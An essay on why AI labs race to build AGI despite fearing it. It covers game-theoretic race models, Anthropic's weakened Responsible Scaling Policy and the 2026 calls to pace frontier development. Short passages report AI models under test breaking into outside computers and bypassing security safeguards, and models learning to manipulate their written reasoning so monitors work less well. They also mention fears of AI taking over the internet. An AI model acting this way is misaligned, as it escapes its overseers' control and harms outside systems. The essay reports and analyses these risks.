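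On 25 May he wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by a non-profit on the world's behalf, with start-up-style pay for the researchers if it worked. He promised to support all regulation. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

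In a second email, in June, Altman set out the mission, "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". Five people (Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman) would decide what counted as the good of the world when this wasn't obvious. Altman also advised holding back a letter on regulation until the new laboratory was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

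In the May email, Altman argued that since nobody can stop AI, someone better should build it first. He did so without addressing the possibility of slowing AI down, the subject of a blog post he had written less than three months earlier. The emails give no indication that he had come to think AI less dangerous since March, and he had not abandoned regulation, although he postponed the letter.

### Openness and control at OpenAI

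OpenAI's founders first proposed to make AI safer by spreading it widely. Altman said in an interview that most people are good and together keep villains in check, and that many AIs would do the same. He thought the real danger was a single AI far more powerful than everything else. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quoted the interview in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015; republished by the Future of Life Institute). Alexander agreed that Altman's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. But he argued that in a hard takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky feared, open research would mostly help whoever was willing to skip the precautions.

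An unnamed correspondent sent Musk the essay in January 2016, and Musk forwarded it to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever replied within the hour that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Sharing was still the right strategy for now, he added, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup". So within a month of the launch, OpenAI's founders had privately accepted that their best-known safety measure was temporary, though in March Greg Brockman proposed telling Wired that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

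The founders then began to distrust one another. In 2017 they concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing, and discussed making OpenAI a for-profit company. According to OpenAI (2024), which was rebutting Musk's lawsuit, he demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the role of chief executive. OpenAI is a party to the dispute, but the emails largely support its account. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but added that this would change quickly.

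That September, Sutskever and Brockman replied that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator. In the same message, they told Altman they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. Musk stepped down as co-chair in February 2018.

### Anthropic and xAI

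Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Dario Amodei later said that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own with people you trust.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the company's reasons for existing. Nobody knew how to train very powerful AI to behave reliably well, and the results could be catastrophic. Anthropic might have preferred the transition to take centuries, but "we have to prepare for the outcomes we anticipate". It argued that safety researchers need the largest models, for four reasons:

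- The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to prove it.

This develops Legg's chicken-and-egg point. Anthropic acknowledged that research done for safety might speed up dangerous technology. It said it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for research, releasing it only after the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed.

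Anthropic also allowed that AI safety might be unsolvable. In that case, it wrote, people "must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems", and its own job would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm. Its position in 2023 was therefore to build first and stop if safety proved unsolvable. It would be hard to know when to stop because, by Anthropic's own account, the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful AI exists.

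In his notes titled *Anthropic*, Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive because it hardly discussed incentives. He wrote that Anthropic's founders, funders and staff would all have strong reasons to accelerate, and that the company did not explain why it would resist those incentives or what effect it expected to have on other companies.

Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Critics suspected that he wanted time to catch up. He did not break the letter's terms, because xAI's first model, Grok, came out in November, after the six months had ended, and was weaker than GPT-4. In July he said that he would pause the most advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. Altman had reasoned the same way in 2015, and OpenAI was now one of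 the companies to beat. Musk hoped to make AI safe by making it so curious about the universe that it would keep people around because they are interesting. This offers limited reassurance, because an AI could find people interesting and still harm them, as scientists do with laboratory mice.

### Four premises

The founders seldom set out the build-first argument in full. Put together from what they wrote, it has four premises:

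1. Someone will build AGI whatever we do.
2. It matters who builds it.
3. We would build it more safely than the others.
4. Our joining would add little to the race.

Founders mention the fourth least, but without it the other three do not show that joining helps, because a careful newcomer can still increase the danger by making everyone else hurry.

### Whether someone will build it anyway

People who say that someone will build AGI anyway may mean that it will happen eventually, or that it will happen soon, before anyone knows how to make it safe. Only the second claim gives a careful person a reason to hurry. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspected that people worried about AI tend to confuse the two, and so treat any delay as worthless if AI can't be stalled forever.

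Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, argued that people hold back valuable technologies all the time. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with little else in common have all avoided cloning people, without an explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. Technologies can also be delayed when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concluded that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

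She also doubted that restraint requires a world government. Everyone avoids eating sand without a treaty because they can see that it would do them no good. If AI is likely to kill its makers, accurate information about that danger might prevent much of the development that a ban would. Shame, professional norms and similar laws passed separately in many countries could prevent some of the rest.

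Her examples show that delay is common, which refutes the claim that it is impossible. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because a country that built it might gain a quick advantage over its neighbours, whereas a country that cloned people would not. The comparison with sand works only for people who are nearly certain of disaster. The machine learning researchers Grace surveyed typically put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10%. Someone who believes that, and also expects enormous benefits, could decide to take the risk.

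Many more companies are trying to build AGI now than in 2015, partly because the founders of several believed, as Altman did, that somebody would build it anyway. The prediction therefore helped bring about the growth that may seem to confirm it. In May 2015 Altman was worried about one rival, a company subject to American law, and he and Musk had money and a large audience. They could have campaigned for a slowdown, though they might have failed. Musk did tell American state governors in July 2017 to regulate AI before it was too late, but that same month he was discussing how to get OpenAI more computing power.

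### Who builds it, and how carefully

Who builds AGI might matter because of the builder's aims or because of how careful the builder is. The emails from 2015 to 2017 mostly concern aims. Musk wrote in February 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Sutskever and Brockman later had the same fear about Musk.

Alexander thought this missed the harder problem. When asked what to do if a villain used a superintelligence, he said he would be overjoyed, because it would mean somebody had learned to control one. Grace objected to racing on similar grounds, writing that safety-minded designers gain nothing by winning if they have no way to make the machine safe enough to survive. Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2002 about his own project.

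Experience since then gives the founders some support. Companies can largely decide how today's models behave, so it matters which company trains them. But the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in July 2026 show that companies' control is incomplete even in systems much weaker than those Alexander had in mind.

The claim to be safer than the others was weak from the start. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, the company Musk and Altman wanted to beat, had called AI the greatest risk of the century before either of them spoke about it in public, so DeepMind had not overlooked the danger. Google may have been dangerous because DeepMind's founders could not control their owner. They spent years asking for more legal independence, and Google turned them down in 2021.

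If good intentions were not enough to constrain Google, OpenAI's founders had reason to expect the same problem once they too needed billions of dollars. Their non-profit created a for-profit arm in 2019, and the future founders of Anthropic left OpenAI the following year. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, regretted it, and left a few months later, in 2024. That year he founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to shield its work from commercial pressure.

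The argument requires only that a newcomer be safer than whoever would otherwise win. It can hold even though most of the founders who thought they would be safer than all their rivals were wrong, since only one company can be the safest. There is some evidence that the companies differ. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ for its safety practices, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and xAI a D. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it grades strictly, and its grades measure published policies better than the chance of a catastrophe. They support Anthropic's claim to be more careful than its rivals far better than they support xAI's.

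### What joining adds to the race

An example with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on the fourth premise. Suppose a rival working alone has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a more careful newcomer would have a 10% chance. Suppose also that the newcomer has a 40% chance of finishing first.

| Situation | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The rival works alone | 20% |
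| The newcomer joins and nobody hurries | 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16% |
| The newcomer joins and competition raises both risks by a quarter | 0.4 × 12.5% + 0.6 × 25% = 20% |
| As in the row above, but the newcomer's research cuts the rival's risk by a quarter | 0.4 × 12.5% + 0.6 × 18.75% ≈ 16% |

Joining lowers the risk by four percentage points if nobody hurries, but not at all if competition makes both builders 25% more dangerous. A smaller increase in danger cancels the benefit if the newcomer is less likely to win. With a one-in-five chance of winning, an increase of about 11% is enough. So a small, careful company has to be more certain than a large one that it is not speeding anyone up.

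Anthropic hopes that rivals will adopt its safety research, as the last row shows. Grace answered that people can do safety research without racing. She built a simple model of two competitors in which unsafe AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. One side puts all its effort into speed but benefits from half of the other side's safety work. Even so, the second side does best by working only on safety and giving up any chance of winning, because a win by a half-safe rival is better than an unsafe win of its own. Anthropic would reply that good safety research is impossible without models near the frontier. If that is true, the second side could not do the safety work that Grace's model assumes.

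The race began before OpenAI opened. In November 2015, Brockman had hoped to enter the field "as a neutral group, looking to collaborate widely". On launch day in December, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone OpenAI had hired, and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. By February 2016, Musk was writing that OpenAI must get the best people in the world "or we will get whipped by Deepmind".

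The effect on the technology was larger. While at OpenAI, members of the team that later founded Anthropic showed how predictably models improve with size and led the training of GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020. Anthropic says they did this partly to make AI that could read and write, so that researchers could train it to engage with human values. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared an internal emergency, and it merged its two main AI laboratories the following April. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had rushed to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was preparing a chatbot. Anthropic was holding back its model at the time, but if the report is right, news of its chatbot still helped lead OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner.

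Yudkowsky had a similar effect without building anything. He helped DeepMind's founders meet their first large investor, and Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI.

It is harder to say how much sooner AGI will arrive because of all this. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT. Even without OpenAI, somebody would probably have released one within a few years. But OpenAI clearly added more than a little to the race, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI could see that when they joined it.

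### A model of the race

Two years before OpenAI opened, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modeled how competition might erode safety. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a number *µ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

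Teams also mind losing more than disinterested scientists do. In the model, this is called enmity, *e*, and it ranges from 0, where a team is just as happy if somebody else succeeds, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is that it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those victories are now riskier by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

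*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With *e* and *µ* both equal to 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity falls to one half, two teams take every precaution and the risk disappears, while five still run a 60% risk.

More information increases the risk. If two fierce rivals know exactly how skilled they both are, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind has to cut corners. Adding teams usually increases the risk too, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams.

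In the model, every team starts out equally willing to be careful, and competition determines how careful each one ends up being. Founders who claim they would be safer than the others usually talk as though their caution would stay fixed during the race. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust and merging teams. In a similar spirit, OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with a safer project that was close to AGI.

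The percentages depend on arbitrary inputs and are not forecasts. The model assumes that precautions always slow teams down, but in practice some precautions help sell the product, as training on people's ratings did. Teams in the model also cannot agree on rules, the remedy Altman had proposed in March 2015.

### When to start if a rival might

Much the same problem has returned with recursive self-improvement. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written in November, Conitzer, a computer scientist who specialises in game theory, asks whether two developers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that situation, each does better by going ahead whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had. The answer depends on how large the danger is and whether a second project adds to it.

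In Vincent Conitzer's model, a developer who starts a project gets a benefit of 1. Each project does expected damage *r* to each side, measured in the same units as the benefit, so *r* can be greater than 1. If the dangers of two projects add up, each side suffers expected damage of 2*r* when both start. If the danger is shared, perhaps because self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, two projects do no more expected damage than one.

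| Dangers | *r* | Both start | You start alone | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Add up | 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| Add up | 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| Shared | 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

The figures are your payoffs. When dangers add up and *r* is 1/4, both sides should start, and both are happy with the result. When *r* is between 1/2 and 1, for example 3/4, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Above 1, starting is a mistake whatever the other side does.

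When the danger is shared and *r* is 3/2, each side's best choice is to do whatever the other does. Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If your neighbour is going to light some, your own candles won't change whether the house burns down, so you might as well enjoy them. But if neither of you lights any, neither has a reason to start. He finds it crazy that both tenants would end up burning candles, and suggests that people might get there by habit, having started with candles too small to do any harm.

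Grace had found the same pattern in 2022. In her version, a side loses 1 unit by building, and a lone builder takes the other side's 10 units unless the AI destroys everything. With a 50% chance of destruction, each side should again copy the other. Each should build whatever the other does if that chance is below 45%, and refrain whatever the other does only if it is above 90%. The second threshold is so high because her players lose the same 10 units whether a rival wins or the world ends, which is the maximum enmity of the 2013 model. Players who thought a rival's victory much better than extinction would stop racing at a far lower chance of destruction.

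These games assume that everybody knows the size of the danger, but Conitzer thinks nobody does. In October 2026, at an event on AI safety, he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting would make sense. One person refused to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others proposed conditions ranging from better computer security to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer believes they disagreed because they were picturing different outcomes. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI, some an AI that runs its own robot factories, and some an AI whose thinking people could not follow.

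The game also changes if the companies disagree about the danger. Suppose one company believes *r* is 1/4 and the other believes it is 3/2. The optimist will start whatever the pessimist does. If the danger is shared, the pessimist then expects to lose less by starting too (1/2 instead of 3/2). If the dangers add up, the pessimist expects to lose less by staying out (3/2 instead of 2). Someone who fears AGI and is sure that a rival will build it is in the pessimist's position, and should join only if a second project would add little danger.

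## Company promises to hold back, and company calls to slow down

A company that joins a race because it fears the outcome can try to reassure people by saying in advance when it will stop or slow down. OpenAI made such a promise in 2018 and Anthropic made a more detailed one in 2023, but each company kept the right to judge whether its conditions had been met. In 2026, many of their leaders and employees asked governments to help them slow down, because no company wanted to do it alone.

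### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

OpenAI's 2018 charter warned that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

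This is a form of pacing. The world would still get AGI, but the writers hoped that having one fewer competitor would mean less haste. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough, had the right values and was ahead.

OpenAI has never announced that a rival met these conditions. It came closest to combining with a rival in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman and then approached Anthropic about a merger, which Anthropic declined. The board was trying to solve a leadership crisis and had not concluded that Anthropic was nearer to AGI.

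By 2026 Anthropic had a fair claim to be the kind of project the charter describes. It had told the American government in March 2025 that it expected very powerful AI by early 2027. In September 2026 Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and beating OpenAI "at its own game", though he was judging mainly by its business. OpenAI could answer that it was at least as close to AGI, since Greg Brockman announced "the AGI era" the same month. The promise applies only when a rival is clearly ahead, not when two companies are level and have the most reason to cut corners, so it now puts little practical limit on OpenAI.

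### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind the frontier?

None of Anthropic's well-known public documents contains a promise not to advance the frontier, though critics often say the company made one and broke it. Its "Core Views" of March 2023 described a policy of generally not publishing research on making models more capable, because Anthropic did not want to speed up progress. Anthropic had also held back the first Claude, but this was a single decision. Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the release by roughly six months because of doubts about the model's safety.

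The stronger evidence that Anthropic promised to hold back is second-hand. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which outperformed GPT-4 in the company's own tests, and people on LessWrong argued about whether this broke a commitment. According to accounts there, Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had understood from Amodei that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Even if he remembered the conversation correctly, "meaningfully" is vague, and such a promise would still have allowed Anthropic to train a record-breaking model without launching it.

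But Anthropic gave other investors reason to expect that it would not stay behind. In a fundraising document that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023, the company planned a model ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day. It predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

The charge of a broken public promise therefore fails, but Anthropic quite likely let some of its supporters believe it would hold back more than it did. Its public reasoning has also changed. In 2023 it presented holding back as a way to avoid speeding up the field. In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's strategy "works better if you are the leading company", though he conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

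He calls this strategy the "Race to the Top": Anthropic adopts a good practice and its rivals copy it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought this clever but worried that candidates might name a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic. His larger objection is that Anthropic is also drawing its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence. Raising them to Anthropic's safety standard does little to make up for that if the standard is itself far too low, as Mowshowitz believes (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

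### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic made its most definite promise in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, a scheme based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need stronger safeguards against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models became more capable before the matching safeguards were ready.

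Anthropic's promise was a conditional halt that applied only to itself and did not depend on what competitors did. The original exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe. A revision in October 2024 added a broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without adequate safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

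The third version, of February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic holds back | When its models outgrow the safeguards for their level | When it thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant and believes it leads the race |
| What it does | Pauses training or delays release until the safeguards are ready | Delays development while it still has a significant lead |
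| If rivals carry on | It still pauses, except in an extreme emergency | It may carry on too |
| Stronger safeguards | Required before more capable models | Public goals, which it can change, and separate advice for the whole industry |
| Reporting | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Regular reports on the overall risk from its models |

Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules, and some companies had, but governments had moved slowly. Tests for dangerous abilities were often too ambiguous to establish with confidence whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. A single company could not reach the highest levels of security without government help. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told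 TIME that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training models while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI systems, had seen an early draft. He told TIME that the change suggested Anthropic was going into triage, because methods of assessing and controlling risk were not keeping up with the models. He liked the plan for more open reporting but feared that, without a fixed stopping point, danger could build gradually and never set off an alarm.

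Anthropic's argument about careless rivals repeats the build-first argument, which the company could have used in 2023 but made the promise anyway. A promise to pause regardless of competitors restrains a company only when competitors are close, and the new policy excuses Anthropic from pausing in that case. The new condition will also seldom apply for long, because by Amodei's own account the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic's best defence is probably that it is being honest. If it would not have stopped, people are better off knowing, and a government that had relied on the old promise can now write a law.

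The public goals have some substance. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had "moderate confidence" that by January 2027 it could be as good at finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as all the outsiders it paid to look for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October. The page also keeps the old wording of any goal that the company meaningfully changes, so outsiders can see what changed. But Anthropic does not have to stop training if it misses such a goal.

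Other companies also left themselves room to loosen their promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a careful rival that is ahead, but in April 2025 the company wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

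The February revision is the clearest change of position in any of these documents, because anyone can compare the texts. Anthropic moved from a conditional halt to a weak form of pacing.

### The employees' statement

In June 2026, four months after giving up its own promise to hold back, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have "the *option* to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. It loosely compared the idea to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The same month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think Anthropic was sincere, and saw "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Stokel-Walker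 (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, noted that Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public days earlier.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It said that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It also said that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers asked the American government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

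The signers asked for the means to slow down. These might include ways to check how much computing power a rival is using, since a country that cannot verify a slowdown has little reason to join one. The signers did not ask anyone to use those means yet, and they named no speed, date or danger that should trigger a slowdown. The statement says only that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". Someone who wanted AI companies to continue at full speed for another two years could sign it in good conscience, as could someone who wanted a halt tomorrow.

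The personal comments below the statement show this range. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said people must coordinate to slow it down. Laura Weidinger of Google wanted assurances about safety and the public interest before companies raced on. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, thought the companies should start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

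The statement warns of danger and calls for preparation to pace AI development. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had already suggested in May 2023 that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grew each year. That same month, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction, but it requested no particular policy. In July 2026, by contrast, more than a thousand employees jointly made a specific request. They included Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, who had far more say than most signers over how fast their companies moved.

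### Pachocki's warning

OpenAI's chief scientist went further two months later. On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) recalled in *An Alien Mind* a night in mid-2023 when a project on models that reason step by step had produced its first good results. He and a colleague stayed at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime.

He now called racing forward at all costs "absurd" for anyone who understood the stakes. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he believed no company had made enough progress on controlling and monitoring its models to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Mowshowitz (2026), in the commentary *An Alien Mind*, summarised him as saying that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that safety also required international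 coordination to enforce formal standards.

This is a call for pacing, and his wording is careful. "Maximum speed" leaves room for nearly maximum speed, and "for much longer" means that the companies need not slow down yet. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, pointed out that OpenAI reported its progress in automating research on the same day. Altman had already asked for pacing in 2015. The new element was that OpenAI's head of research said safety work was falling behind.

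The Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (roughly, "We mustn't let Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI scare us"; Huxiu, 2026) criticises Pachocki's reasoning. OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring the reasoning that its models write out, and the commentary starts from his admission that this is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with conversation and tool use, they are getting better at manipulating what they write, and stronger ones can think well without writing anything down. Part of his remedy was an automated researcher to work on safety, and the commentary objected that this meant using a machine people do not understand to solve the problem of not understanding it.

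That is a real difficulty, but it can sometimes be overcome. People can check some results without understanding whoever produced them, as a referee checks a proof. This kind of checking doesn't work for an assurance that a new model has no hidden aims.

The commentary also argued that it was contradictory to train smarter models quickly, as a defence against other people's AI, while asking everyone to slow down. It predicted that the training would happen and the slowdown would not. But someone can consistently want everyone to slow down and refuse to do so alone, as both players do in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The objection about fairness is harder to answer. If everyone slows down equally, the leaders stay in front, and the commentary concluded that China should keep to its own pace. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September that China was calling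 the campaign a "Cold War tactic". Amodei's plan gave some grounds for that suspicion, because it proposed cooperating with China on safety while continuing to limit the chips China can buy.

### Amodei's first essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of their models. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also worried by that summer's security incidents, in which models under test had attacked outside computers. He thought a more capable group of such models might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

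He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that outsiders can check what it does. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

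He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He guessed that an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei acknowledged that he had changed his mind. He wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but called current models a "gold mine" of insight. His position resembles Nick Bostrom's advice to go quickly at first and pause once there is an advanced system to study.

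Extra time is worth more to safety researchers now for this reason, but it could still have been valuable in 2023, because governments could have used it too. The employees complained in July 2026 that the world had no tools for slowing AI down. People could have spent the previous three years developing verification methods and negotiating agreements without a more capable model.

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but argued that AI companies should not be the ones to regulate themselves. He noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, complained that technology companies often say one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills that would require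 outside audits. Comparing a company's statements with its lobbying is a good test for all these calls, because a company that wants the government to slow everyone down should at least not oppose the laws that would do it.

### The sequel and its numbers

Amodei's second essay came out on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

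Amodei's view on stopping was not new, since Anthropic had said much the same in 2023. The promise in brackets resembles a conditional halt but reverses the burden of proof. Under a conditional halt, developers wait until someone shows that AGI is safe, whereas under Amodei's promise Anthropic continues until something convinces it that AGI cannot be made safe.

He also denied that the Race to the Top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", which is nearly a definition of the build-first argument. Yet the first of his three reasons against a pause was that authoritarian states must not get there first. He denies that the argument describes Anthropic's rivalry with other companies but accepts it for the rivalry between countries.

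The essay is more specific than its predecessor about speed, and it contains three figures:

- **14 days.** After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and "a first small step".
- **60 to 90 days.** He suggested that the law should require a wait of this length at first for any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, and that a government agency should be able to lengthen it substantially.
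- **At least six weeks.** Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's behaviour and to protect the finished model from theft.

The waiting periods are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself with no human involvement. Amodei thought this might soon be possible and would be dangerous for any company to attempt. The waits would also give researchers time to study a new model before it helped make another. Amodei also asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and for a power to block models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities.

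Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better misuse filters, and was moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to making them safe, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company will extend the pretraining delay if it is not satisfied by January. But smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei wrote in a footnote that this would make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to a TechCrunch article reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

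OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them bypassed its security safeguards, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed adjustable limits on superintelligence, which would in effect pace development below the limit and conditionally halt it above. Anthropic's delay was more unusual, because Amodei said that no incident had caused it. Its delay is the best evidence so far that a leading company will slow down a little without waiting for its rivals.

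Outsiders can't easily judge how much the pause set Anthropic back. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one LessWrong reader wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a fake pause. Investors do not seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though share prices move for many reasons.

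### Too little, or too much

Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the sequel, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, said he should have written 85 instead of 50. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the policy would give humanity 84 more days.

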